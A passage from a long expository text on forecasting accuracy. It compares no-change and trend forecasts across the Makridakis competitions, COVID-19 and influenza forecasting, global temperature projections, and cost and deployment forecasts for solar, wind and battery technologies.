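The simple methods eventually lost their lead. Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, won M4 against 48 other individuals and teams, according to INSEAD's *Decision makers should rely on hybrid forecasting models*. He fitted exponential smoothing to each series separately and combined it with a neural network trained on many series at once. His error was 11.4%, about 9% lower than that of the averaged smoothing methods. All six entries that used only machine learning were less accurate than the averaged smoothing methods, and five were less accurate than the no-change forecast.

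In M5, held in 2020, machine learning won outright. Entrants forecast daily unit sales at Walmart 28 days ahead, both for more than 30,000 combinations of product and store and for aggregates of those series. The winner used decision trees trained across many products, and its error was 22% lower than that of the organisers' best benchmark, an automatic form of exponential smoothing. But only 415 of the 5,507 teams (7.5%) beat that benchmark, and fewer than half beat a plain no-change forecast. The winning methods learned from thousands of related series, as well as prices and a calendar of holidays and events, whereas a forecaster of a single technology has no comparable data.

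The M6 competition returned to traded prices. *The M6 forecasting competition*, by Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, presented it as a contribution to the debate over whether market prices already reflect what investors know. Each month for a year, teams estimated the probability that each of 100 stocks and funds would land in each fifth of the group, ranked by return. The benchmark assumed no knowledge and gave every fifth a 20% chance. Only about a quarter of the 163 teams beat it, a result similar to the one for currencies.

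### The case for conservative forecasting

J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, had argued for simple methods since before the first competition. As an engineer at Eastman Kodak in the early 1960s, he replaced one employee's judgmental forecasts of colour print orders with exponential smoothing, which was more accurate for nearly every item. Armstrong (1984) examined whether the sophisticated techniques developed since then had improved short-range forecasts in *Forecasting by Extrapolation*. The difference was negligible in 21 of 39 published comparisons, while the more sophisticated method was more accurate in 11 and the simpler one in seven.

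Armstrong then excluded six of the 11 studies. Later work had challenged three of them, and the other three showed only that exponential smoothing, which was available before 1960, beat a cruder method. That left five studies favouring sophisticated methods and seven favouring simple ones. He made no similar exclusions from the studies that favoured simple methods, but even in the original count, sophisticated methods clearly won in only 28% of cases.

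A statistical reason to expect this is that every constant estimated from data adds some error. Armstrong cites a result that, with n observations, each unnecessary constant raises the expected squared error by about 1/n. The estimated drift in the random-walk model adds error in the same way. A complex model fits past data better because it also fits the noise.

Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, extended the count to 97 comparisons in 32 papers. They called a method simple if the people using its forecasts could understand it. They reported that simple methods were at least as accurate as complex ones in 84% of the comparisons, and that complex methods had errors 27% larger on average.

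Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, turned the argument into a general principle that forecasts should be conservative, meaning that they should agree with everything known about the situation and about which forecasting methods work. They had first defined conservatism as predicting less change when uncertain, but dropped that definition because existing knowledge may support a large change. From the final definition they derived 28 guidelines, such as combining forecasts, using the longest available record and damping unstable trends. They found evidence on 21 of the guidelines, and 102 of 105 papers supported them. Following a guideline reduced errors by 31% on average.

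Damping trends reduced errors by 12% on average across eight papers, and it helped in all but one. When a trend runs against the forces that experts expect to drive the series, the guidelines advise ignoring the trend. In tests on four sets of such series, this reduced the median error by 17% one step ahead and by 43% at long horizons. Green and Armstrong also favour no-change forecasts for global temperature.

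Armstrong and colleagues give different advice for technology. They use Moore's Law, which they describe as a doubling of computer performance roughly every two years, as an example of a trend that forecasters should not damp. It had held for more than half a century, and they saw reason to think that its causes would persist. As they interpret it, the Golden Rule therefore does not support a no-change forecast for computing.

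### How much the counts prove

The people who proposed the rule also searched for the studies, decided which guideline each one bore on and judged whether it supported the rule. They asked for contrary evidence, sent their summaries to the researchers they cited and published their ratings. Of the researchers they could reach, 84% replied. Still, the count of 102 out of 105 measures agreement with a checklist, and most of the checklist doesn't concern trends. Only about ten of the papers test whether to reduce a trend, and they are not independent of one another. Two of the eight on damping, the 1982 competition and Gardner and McKenzie's first paper, use the same 1,001 series.

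The results also depend on which methods are compared. Armstrong's 1984 review places both no-change and constant-trend forecasts at the simple end of the scale, so its results do not show which of the two is better. Green and Armstrong compare simple methods with the average complex method. The simplest suitable methods had errors 34% lower in the first competition and 27% lower in M2, but only about 1% lower in M3. They suggest that the gap narrowed because entrants had learned from earlier rounds and fewer of the complex methods that had failed badly took part. M4 and M5, which came after their count, showed that the best complex method can beat simple methods even when the typical complex method does not.

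The rule is defined so broadly that it is hard to refute. It counts as confirmed when a damped forecast is more accurate, because damping is conservative, and also when a full trend is more accurate, because the knowledge behind the trend is then judged sound. The rule gives clear guidance only where people already agree on what drives a trend and whether it will last, and they often disagree about this for new technologies.

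The competitions also tested a limited range of series and horizons. In the first competition, each method that covered the full set made 13,816 forecasts, of which 80% were for monthly series and 8% for yearly ones. Yearly forecasts in M, M3 and M4 extended at most six years ahead, and M5 forecasts extended four weeks. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) have proposed extending competitions beyond business forecasting.

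### Straight lines and constant percentages

Few of the standard methods in these competitions could project a constant percentage change. Gardner and McKenzie's formula produces exponential growth when φ is above 1, but they considered this "probably a dangerous option" for automatic forecasting and kept φ between 0 and 1. Some entrants, such as the Box–Jenkins analysts, could work in logarithms when a series seemed to grow exponentially. But the "trend" that did poorly in the early rounds was usually a straight line in the original units.

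For technologies this difference is large. Take a cost that has been falling by 10% a year in logarithms, like the price of solar modules, and a quantity that has been rising at the same rate. Both stand at 100 today, and each method extends the latest yearly change for ten years:

| Forecast for ten years ahead | Falling cost | Rising quantity |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 100 |
| Straight line | −5 | 195 |
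| Damped trend, φ = 0.9 | 38 | 156 |
| Constant percentage change | 37 | 272 |

For the falling cost, the straight line gives an impossible negative price, while the damped trend almost matches the constant percentage decline. When a price falls by a constant percentage, each yearly fall is a fixed fraction of the one before, about 0.905 here, and a damped trend with a φ of 0.905 assumes the same pattern. Damping such a series in its original units is therefore a way of extrapolating its exponential trend. For the rising quantity, the damped forecast assumes that exponential growth stops at once and that even the yearly additions shrink.

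The competitions' result in favour of damping therefore does not necessarily apply to a forecast in logarithms, where a φ below 1 makes the percentage rate of change fade. How fast it should fade depends on how long such rates have lasted in the technology being forecast or in similar ones. Monthly sales figures are little help in judging this, and damping helped least on the yearly series, which are the closest thing in the competitions to a technology's record.

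## Epidemics and global temperature

The methods in the forecasting competitions used only past values, and most entrants knew little about what drove each series. Scientists know far more about why epidemics grow and why the planet warms. Researchers in both fields have compared elaborate models with a no-change forecast, at horizons from one week to a century.

### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. Universities, companies and individuals sent it weekly forecasts of reported deaths, and later of cases and hospital admissions, mostly for one to four weeks ahead. The organisers combined these into an ensemble forecast, which the CDC published. From July 2020, the ensemble was the median of the submissions.

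The organisers also entered a no-change baseline. Its central forecast for each coming week is the latest weekly count, and its range is based on how much the count has changed from week to week in the past.

The margin matters because the Hub's main measure, the weighted interval score, covers the whole range of a forecast. Lower scores are better. For a 50% interval, the score is the width of the interval plus four times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. If a team's 50% interval is 40 to 60 deaths and 30 people die, the score is 20 + 4 × 10 = 60. The full measure is a weighted average of such scores over several intervals, together with the error of the central forecast.

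Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared the baseline with 27 other models over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. Eighteen of the 27 had a lower error than the baseline when forecasting deaths in the 50 states. The ensemble had the lowest error, 39% below the baseline's, and was the only model that beat the baseline in every location.

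The models' advantage over the baseline grew with the horizon. One week ahead, 11 models beat it, and the best had an error 30% lower. Four weeks ahead, 19 models beat it, and the best had an error 43% lower. The drift-to-noise rule would suggest this, since the rise or fall of a wave adds up over four weeks but is hard to tell from noise over one. Nearly all the models also used case counts, which are a useful early signal because many of the people who will die in the next few weeks have already tested positive.

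Forecasters of cases had no comparable signal and did much worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million forecasts made between July 2020 and December 2021. Only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline for states, and 11 beat it for the whole country. Lopez and colleagues write in their abstract that most case forecasts outperformed the baseline, but most teams did not beat it for states. Forecasts were also less accurate four weeks ahead than one week ahead.

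The teams did worst when cases were rising and next worst when they were falling. The baseline beat most of them in both phases, even though its flat central forecast was bound to be wrong, because its range was wide and most teams' ranges were too narrow. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside ranges that should have contained 95% of them. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021.

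Teams generally forecast too few cases when cases were rising and too many when they were falling. Forecasts of a further increase were most common around the peaks, when growth was ending. The ensemble and one other model beat the baseline in every phase, but the other model's team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave.

Later influenza forecasts also had mixed results. In the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons, FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting exercise, collected forecasts of hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza. Six models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 did in the second, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*. In the first season, a statistical time-series model had the lowest error, 26% below the baseline's, while the ensemble's was 18% below. The models that beat the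 baseline ranged from simulations of disease transmission to a basic regression on recent values, so a complex model was not necessary.

### Why exponential growth stops

An epidemic grows exponentially while each infected person infects, on average, more than one other. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, R. If R stays at 2, new cases double with every round of infection. But people who have recovered are usually immune for a time, so the virus has fewer people left to infect. If R is 2 when everyone is susceptible, it falls to 2s when only a share s of people still are, and growth ends once s falls below one half.

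Suppose a town of 100,000 people has 1,000 cases in week 0, each round of infection takes a week, and new cases next week equal 2 × this week's cases × the share still susceptible. The table compares two forecasts of weekly cases two weeks ahead, one that repeats the current figure and one that extends the latest weekly growth rate.

| Week of forecast | No change | Constant growth rate | Outcome two weeks later |
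|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,800 | 14,500 | 12,300 |
| 3 | 7,200 | 24,900 | 18,200 |
| 4 | 12,300 | 36,500 | 20,200 |
| 5 | 18,200 | 39,400 | 14,300 |
| 6 | 20,200 | 24,900 | 6,000 |
| 7 | 14,300 | 7,100 | 1,800 |

The trend forecast is better than the no-change forecast in weeks 2 and 3, and again in week 7, when cases are clearly falling. Around the peak it is much worse, and in week 5 it is nearly three times too high. These errors dominate the average because they come when case numbers are largest. Over the six forecasts, the mean error is about 12,400 cases for the trend and 9,600 for no change.

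In a real epidemic, behaviour can end growth long before half the population is immune. People meet less often when hospitals fill up, and governments close schools. Growth may resume when cases fall and people relax, or when a new variant appears. These changes are hard to model, and only three of the 26 case models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period. Cramer and colleagues point out that forecasts may also influence the outcome if people act on them.

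A forecaster can therefore be sure that exponential growth will end, but not in which week. Forecasting the next wave is no easier. Two teams regularly forecast deaths in all 50 states 20 weeks ahead, and their errors were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week, mainly because they underestimated the chance of new increases.

### The no-change forecast for global temperature

Global temperature changes much more slowly than an epidemic, and even in a warming climate one year can easily be cooler than the last. Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009) argued in *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making* that the no-change forecast was the appropriate benchmark and that forecasters had little room to improve on it. They started from an 800,000-year ice-core record of Antarctic temperatures, which has large irregular swings and no obvious trend.

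Green and colleagues then used the thermometer record of the UK Met Office's Hadley Centre for 1850 to 2007. They took each year's global temperature as the forecast for every later year, up to 100 years ahead, which gave 10,750 forecasts. The mean absolute error was below 0.1 °C one year ahead, 0.18 °C at 20 years, 0.24 °C at 50 years and below 0.4 °C at 100 years. They considered these errors so small that even perfect forecasts would be unlikely to help policymakers.

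They compared the benchmark with a warming rate of 0.03 °C a year that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, projected in 1992. The table gives the projection's total error divided by that of the no-change forecast, so a figure below 1 means the projection had the smaller error.

| Years forecast | Starting point | Temperature data | Error ratio |
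|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2008 | 1991 only | Thermometers | 0.98 |
| 1992–2008 | 1991 only | Satellites | 1.82 |
| 1992–2008 | Every year | Thermometers | 0.84 |
| 1992–2008 | Every year | Satellites | 0.95 |
| 1851–1975 | 1850 only | Thermometers | 10.1 |
| 1851–1975 | Every year | Thermometers | 7.67 |

The large ratios in the last two rows do not measure the accuracy of any IPCC forecast. At 0.03 °C a year from 1850, the world would have warmed by 3.75 °C by 1975. Green and colleagues justified applying that rate by saying that greenhouse gases were growing exponentially in that period too. However, atmospheric carbon dioxide increased far more slowly then than the IPCC expected for the following century, so there was no physical reason to expect the same warming.

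The rows for 1992 to 2008 are a fairer test, and they show the two forecasts to be nearly equal in accuracy. The projection was at least as accurate as the no-change forecast in three of the four comparisons, but 17 years is short for a slow trend, and the result varies with the starting year and the data. A forecast of 0.03 °C a year is more accurate than no change whenever the world warms by more than about 0.015 °C a year, by the arithmetic for trend breaks.

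Green and colleagues rejected the belief that the past is no guide because "things have changed". They cited a bet that the economist Julian Simon won against the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected the prices of five metals to rise between 1980 and 1990. But instead of forecasting no change, Simon expected a long decline in real prices to continue because human ingenuity would go on making resources cheaper. The argument for global warming has the same form, since it also projects a trend and gives a cause for it.

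RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, disputed the no-change forecast early on. Responding to a paper by Green and Armstrong, it cited a 2007 comparison in *Science* as evidence that IPCC projections had already beaten such a model. Green and Armstrong did not change their position. *Forecasting global climate change* (Green and Armstrong, 2014) applied their Golden Rule of conservative forecasting and concluded that forecasts of dangerous warming violated it.

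### Tests by forecasters and climate scientists

Fildes and Kourentzes (2011), in *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change*, tested the no-change forecast against several methods from the forecasting competitions. They refitted each method to the data available at successive dates and forecast global temperature up to 20 years ahead. One method was a neural network that used past temperatures and carbon dioxide emissions. The table gives mean absolute errors in °C.

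| Horizon | Years forecast | No change | Linear trend (Holt) | Damped trend | Network with emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1948–2007 | 0.152 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.154 |
| 10 years | 1992–2007 | 0.202 | 0.088 | 0.195 | 0.088 |
| 20 years | 1958–2007 | 0.202 | 0.355 | 0.230 | 0.195 |
| 20 years | 1978–2007 | 0.273 | 0.306 | 0.287 | 0.131 |
| 20 years | 2002–2007 | 0.386 | 0.195 | 0.402 | 0.125 |

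Over the longest periods, the no-change forecast beat the linear trend, as Green and colleagues would have expected. Temperatures rose quickly from about 1920 to 1940, were roughly stable until 1970 and then rose again, so extending the latest trend gave wrong forecasts after each break. In the most recent years, the linear trend had less than half the error of the no-change forecast at ten years ahead and about half at 20. Damping the trend, which helped in the forecasting competitions, removed nearly all of this advantage.

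The network with emissions was the most accurate of the four methods in all three 20-year comparisons. This suggests that information about the cause of warming helps most at long horizons. However, the last row covers only six forecasts, and Fildes and Kourentzes acknowledged that comparing many methods after the fact can make the best ones look more accurate than they are.

They also compared these methods with a physical climate model from the Hadley Centre that starts each forecast from the observed state of the atmosphere and ocean. For ten-year forecasts of 1992 to 2007, its error was 0.127 °C, lower than that of no change but higher than that of the linear trend. At six individual locations, however, ten-year forecasts from a set of climate simulations had errors 2.7 times those of no change, while the linear trend's errors were 1.14 times those of no change. Local fluctuations are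 much larger than the trend, and these simulations did not start from observed conditions.

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tested physical models over a longer period. It compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed publication, up to 2017 at the latest. All 17 beat a no-change forecast, with an average skill score of 0.69. The score compares root mean squared errors, so a projection's typical error was about 31% of the no-change error. Ten of the projections were consistent with the observed warming by the paper's statistical test.

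Some of the misses came from wrong assumptions about emissions. The scenario that the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues considered most plausible in 1988 overestimated later warming by about 54%. This was partly because it assumed that climate forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other factors trap, would grow 27% faster than it did. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared warming per unit of forcing, and by that measure 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations.

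This second comparison tests the physics rather than the forecast, because a forecaster in 1988 had to guess future emissions. Meese and Rogoff also supplied exchange-rate models with the actual future values of their inputs, and those models were still less accurate than a no-change forecast. The climate models outperformed a no-change forecast even without that information. However, the 17 projections are not independent, because several came from the same models under different scenarios and all of them cover the same few decades of Earth's climate.

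The projections from the early 1970s are the most informative, because scientists then thought the world had been cooling for some decades, and extending the recent record would have given flat or falling temperatures. The physical models instead predicted warming from the expected rise in carbon dioxide. Three of the four projections published in 1970 and 1971 had skill scores of 0.78 or more against a no-change forecast. The fourth, which scored 0.19, came from a model with an unusually low sensitivity to carbon dioxide. Projections from 1972 and 1975 scored 0.83 and 0.85.

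### The forecasts scored against 2025

Fildes and Kourentzes also published forecasts from 2007, when the global temperature was 0.398 °C above the 1961–1990 average. In 2025 it was 1.05 °C above that average, according to the Climatic Research Unit's *HadCRUT5 Analysis*. The next table compares the 2025 temperature with each forecast, interpolated linearly between the published values for 2017 and 2027. It also includes the 1992 projection and a scenario from the IPCC's 2007 report, both as constant warming rates.

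| Forecast made from 2007 | Forecast for 2025 (°C) | Too low by (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, past temperatures only | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| No change | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Damped trend | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Neural network with emissions | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| IPCC 2007 scenario, 0.018 °C a year | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Linear trend (Holt) | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| IPCC 1992 rate, 0.03 °C a year | 0.94 | 0.11 |

Every forecast was too low, and the no-change forecast was the second worst. Part of each error arises because the current version of the temperature series is warmer than the one used in 2011, probably by about a tenth of a degree in recent years. The final year also makes the forecasts with faster warming rates look more accurate, because it came at the end of an unusually warm run. That run included 2024, the warmest year on record, at 1.53 °C above the 1850–1900 average, according to Osborn and Jones's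 *Global Temperature Record*.

Green and colleagues forecast that every remaining year of the century would stay within 0.5 °C of 2008. Because 2008 was slightly cooler than 2007, the upper limit was below 1.0 °C above the 1961–1990 average, even with a tenth of a degree added for the change in data. 2023, 2024 and 2025 all exceeded that limit, and 2025 was the coolest of the three. The Met Office's *2025 continues series of world's three warmest years* gives a three-year average of 1.47 °C above 1850–1900.

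### How long a cause keeps acting

An epidemic slows its own growth, because each infection leaves fewer people to infect and rising cases make people more careful. The reproduction number R can fall from well above 1 to below it in a few weeks, so the growth rate may change sign within the forecast period. Warming has no comparable brake, because much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries and a warmer year does little to reduce the next year's emissions.

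A no-change forecast beats the extrapolation of a well-measured warming trend only if the rate of warming falls below about half its past value. That would take a large change in emissions or other forcings, which usually needs decades. Over one year, the no-change forecast is only slightly less accurate, because natural fluctuations of about 0.1 °C hide a trend of 0.02 or 0.03 °C a year. Over 20 years, the same trend amounts to 0.4 to 0.6 °C.

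## The cost and spread of energy technologies

The inflation-adjusted price of coal has risen and fallen by a factor of about three over the past 150 years, without any lasting trend. Farmer and Lafond could not distinguish the series from a random walk without drift, and a no-change forecast is hard to beat for such a series. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, so a no-change forecast would have been far too high. Both products supply energy, and a forecaster needs a way to tell in advance which of them a new technology will resemble.

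### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, plastics, wind turbines, milk and beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. For each possible starting year, they averaged the five latest yearly changes and projected costs forward at that average rate as far as the data allowed, up to 20 years. This produced 6,391 hindcasts.

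Long series dominate the total number of hindcasts. The 79 years of US milk costs account for 1,270, about a fifth, while the ten years of polypropylene costs account for ten. Farmer and Lafond checked that the results held when they weighted every technology equally and when they dropped half of the technologies at random.

To compare hard drives and aluminium on one scale, they divided each forecast error by the noise in the five past changes used to make the forecast. If the drift is steady and the shocks are independent, the expected squared error should grow in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the horizon in years and m is the number of past changes. With m = 5, misjudging the drift accounts for half of the expected squared error at five years and four-fifths at 20 years.

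The actual errors grew with the horizon in this way, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond attribute the gap to shocks that carry over into the next year. A carry-over share θ of 0.63 reproduced the errors well at nearly every horizon.

The average θ estimated from the individual series was lower, at 0.27 after excluding eight series whose estimates lay at the edge of the possible range. Yearly averages of a pure random walk would give almost exactly this value, through the same averaging effect that made the exchange-rate models look better than they were. Something else must explain the rest of the higher estimate, possibly trend breaks, which several of the series contain and the model leaves out. A forecaster who extends an outdated rate makes errors that build up year after year, much as carried-over shocks do.

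Whatever its source, the correlation raises the bar for a trend forecast, because the average of a few past changes becomes a less reliable guide to the drift. At long horizons, and with a reasonably long record, the trend now beats no change only if

|μ| > (K/√m) × (1 + θ)/√(1 + θ²).

For θ = 0.63, the extra factor is about 1.4. It is close to 1 for forecasts one year ahead, because the shock that distorts the latest measured change also carries over into next year's cost.

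A cost trend estimated from only five yearly changes beats a no-change forecast at long horizons if the average yearly rate of decline is more than about 0.59 times the noise, K. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also noisier, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of decline. Together, these figures imply that the trend forecast is better if the cost is falling by more than about 2% a year.

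When Farmer and Lafond raised the number of past changes used in each forecast from four to 16, the errors shrank roughly as they would if costs followed a steady drift. In the first Makridakis competition, by contrast, the length of the record made no difference to how the methods compared, which suggests that technology costs keep their trends for longer than most business series. Beyond 11 years, however, costs tended to be somewhat higher than forecast from the trend, although few technologies have records long enough to test this.

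### The thirteen missing series

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including crude oil, petrol, corn, cane sugar, magnesium and gas-fired power. They kept a series only if it passed a one-sided test at the 10% level, which required its estimated decline to be at least 1.3 to 1.4 standard errors from zero. A trend forecast starts to beat a no-change forecast at 1.4 standard errors, so the test removed almost exactly the series for which a no-change forecast should be more accurate.

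Farmer and Lafond had good reason for this, since they wanted to study technologies that improve. But they applied the test to each complete record, including the years that the hindcasts then tried to predict. Someone forecasting in 1975 could not have known which technologies would pass.

The original 66 technologies were not a random sample either, since the main criterion for inclusion was the availability of data. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, write that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant, and that only a select group improves exponentially. In the Farmer and Lafond data, 53 of the 66 are in that group. The hindcasts are therefore good evidence that an established cost decline tends to last, but much weaker evidence that a new technology's cost will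 decline.

### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that costs depend on experience rather than on time. Under Wright's law, every doubling of cumulative production cuts the unit cost by a fixed percentage, known as the learning rate:

cost = a × (cumulative production)⁻ʷ, with a learning rate of 1 − 2⁻ʷ.

*The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) uses a learning rate of 20%, or a w of 0.32, as the base case for mass-produced modular equipment.

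Under Wright's law, if cumulative production grows at a constant rate g, measured in logarithms, cost falls at the constant rate w × g, where w is the law's exponent. The forecast is then the same as extending a constant yearly decline, which researchers call a generalised Moore's law. According to Way and colleagues, solar output grew by 44% a year over three decades. With a 20% learning rate, that implies a yearly fall in cost of about 12%, not far from the 10% by which module costs fell. If growth in production slowed to 12% a year, Wright's law would predict that costs fall by less than 4% a year, whereas the generalised Moore's law would still predict 10%.

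Hindcasts have not clearly shown whether Wright's law or Moore's law gives better forecasts. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, by a thin margin. Farmer and Lafond describe the two laws as roughly tied. The two give similar forecasts when production grows exponentially, as it often does for decades in a successful technology.

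A forecaster who uses Wright's law also has to forecast production. Way and colleagues' hindcasts for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers used actual later production, and most of the later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell inside the 95% ranges. These hindcasts test the link between production and cost, but nobody could have published them as forecasts at the time, because later production was not yet known. Way and colleagues also accept that experience does not itself cut costs, but stands in for research, effort and other things that tend to grow with it.

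### Experts against cost models

When a technology has little history, analysts often use expert elicitation, a formal survey in which specialists give a range of likely future costs. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested such surveys against four models based on either Wright's law or the generalised Moore's law. They found six energy technologies with both kinds of forecast, made up to ten years earlier, and compared the forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

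The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an Italian climate research centre's account of the study, reports that the central forecasts of both experts and models were above the actual cost for five of the six.

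Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is a structural change across the energy sector, as policies and market forces sped up progress in several technologies at once. If so, the six results are closer to one observation than to six independent ones. The researchers warned against concluding that models beat experts in general.

Wind costs also fell faster than experts had expected. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs to fall by 37% to 49% by 2050, which would leave them 50% below the 2015 predictions. Extrapolating the long-run trend would also have underestimated the decline. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that the learning rate for onshore wind averaged 35% to 46% over the preceding five years, two to four times its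 long-run value.

### Projected and actual solar costs

The largest errors came from integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate, and which the IPCC uses to compare climate policies. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 scenarios that nine modelling teams ran for one comparison project. The cost of building solar power systems fell by an average of 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020 in these scenarios, and by less than 6% a year in all of them. The actual cost fell by 15% a year. The table shows how these rates compound over the decade, along with the average decline of 10% a year for solar modules since 1980.

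| Assumed yearly fall, 2010–2020 | Cost in 2020 (2010 = 100) | Too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| None (no change) | 100 | 5.1 |
| 2.6% (average scenario) | 77 | 3.9 |
| 6% (above every scenario) | 54 | 2.7 |
| 10% (long-run trend for modules) | 35 | 1.8 |
| 15% (actual) | 20 | – |

The average scenario was closer to the no-change forecast than to the trend. Many of the models include Wright's law, but their builders added floors below which costs could not fall and limits on how quickly solar could spread. Without such limits, a model that minimizes the cost of the energy system may switch to solar implausibly fast. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for the floors, and actual costs have repeatedly fallen below them.

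*Clean technology cost projections* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025) compiles projections from 114 studies and cites recent findings that many projections for solar and batteries are still too pessimistic.

Way and colleagues made their own cost forecasts from data up to 2020. The forecasts depend on how much of each technology the world builds, but they start from cost declines of roughly 10% a year, and that rate can already be compared with prices since 2020.

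- **Solar electricity.** The International Renewable Energy Agency put the world average at 5.7 US cents per kilowatt-hour for plants completed in 2020, or about 6.9 cents in 2024 money. Four years at 10% gives 4.5 cents. The agency's figure for 2024 was 4.3 cents.
- **Battery packs.** In BloombergNEF's yearly survey, the average price was $137 per kilowatt-hour in 2020, or about $170 in 2025 money. Five years at 10% gives $100, and the 2025 survey found $108.

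In both cases the trend was within about 8% of the outcome, while a no-change forecast would have been nearly 60% too high. For batteries in 2022, however, a no-change forecast would have been more accurate than the trend. Lithium had become expensive, and the average pack cost $151, almost the same as in 2020 after adjusting for inflation.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar modules can be tested over a longer period. Extending their trend from $0.82 a watt in 2013 gives about $0.25 in 2025, with a 95% range of roughly $0.05 to $1.27. Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for around $0.10 in 2025, or $0.07 in 2013 money, which is within the range but less than a third of the central forecast. These prices somewhat overstate progress, because a glut of factories had pushed many makers into selling at a loss, and buyers behind tariff barriers paid more.

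### Yearly solar installations

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of mainly wealthy countries, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. For a long time its main scenario showed the world adding solar panels at a nearly constant pace. The table gives the projected average yearly growth in total capacity to 2040, rounded and in gigawatts (GW).

| Outlook | Capacity a year earlier | Projected for 2040 | Average yearly increase | Added in the previous year |
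|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 300 | 2,070 | 74 | 75 |
| 2018 | 400 | 2,540 | 93 | 100 |
| 2019 | 500 | 3,140 | 120 | 100 |

Each average is close to what the world had just installed. In effect, these were no-change forecasts for yearly additions, and each new outlook started from a higher level. Actual additions reached about 450 GW in 2023 and 600 GW in 2024. Total capacity passed 2,000 GW in late 2024, roughly 15 years earlier than the 2017 outlook projected.

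The agency replies that its outlooks contain scenarios, not forecasts. The scenario in the table assumes only the policies that governments had already adopted or announced, and governments later adopted more. This is a reasonable defence of the installation figures, which would be too low if policy became more generous. It works less well for costs. Way and colleagues found that even the agency's most optimistic cost projections, including those from scenarios with the strongest climate policies, were too high, so a shortage of policy cannot explain the error.

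Extrapolating the full growth rate can also produce large errors. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated solar's past growth and found that it would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They contrasted this with an ambitious IEA scenario in which solar panels supply 16% of electricity in 2050. By 2024, solar supplied about 7% of electricity, which was itself only about a fifth of the energy that consumers used. The extrapolation will therefore be far too high, but solar will probably pass 16% of electricity long before 2050. Farmer and Lafond had cautioned that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential path.

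The next table applies several rules to the world's solar generation, which was 255 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2015, 700 in 2019 and about 850 in 2020.

| Rule applied from 2020 | Generation in 2024 (TWh) |
|---|---|
| No change in generation | 850 |
| No change in the yearly addition | 1,450 |
| 12% a year (scenario by Way and colleagues, based on IEA outlooks) | 1,340 |
| 27% a year (trend of the last five years) | 2,210 |
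| 28% a year (fast-transition scenario by Way and colleagues) | 2,280 |
| 44% a year (trend of the last 30 years) | 3,650 |
| Actual | 2,100 |

The five-year trend in solar installations missed by about 5% and the 30-year trend by more than 70%. The longer trend included the early years, when solar grew fastest because it started from almost nothing, and growth had already slowed. Cost forecasts, by contrast, were most accurate when they used the longest available record.

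Growth has to slow further at some point, and forecasters often represent this with an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. The ceiling is hard to estimate from the early part of the curve. Simulations in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis (Wagenvoort, 2026), show that standard methods tend to put the ceiling too low, sometimes even when 30% of the curve is visible. An S-curve fitted to a young technology is therefore likely to forecast a slowdown too soon.

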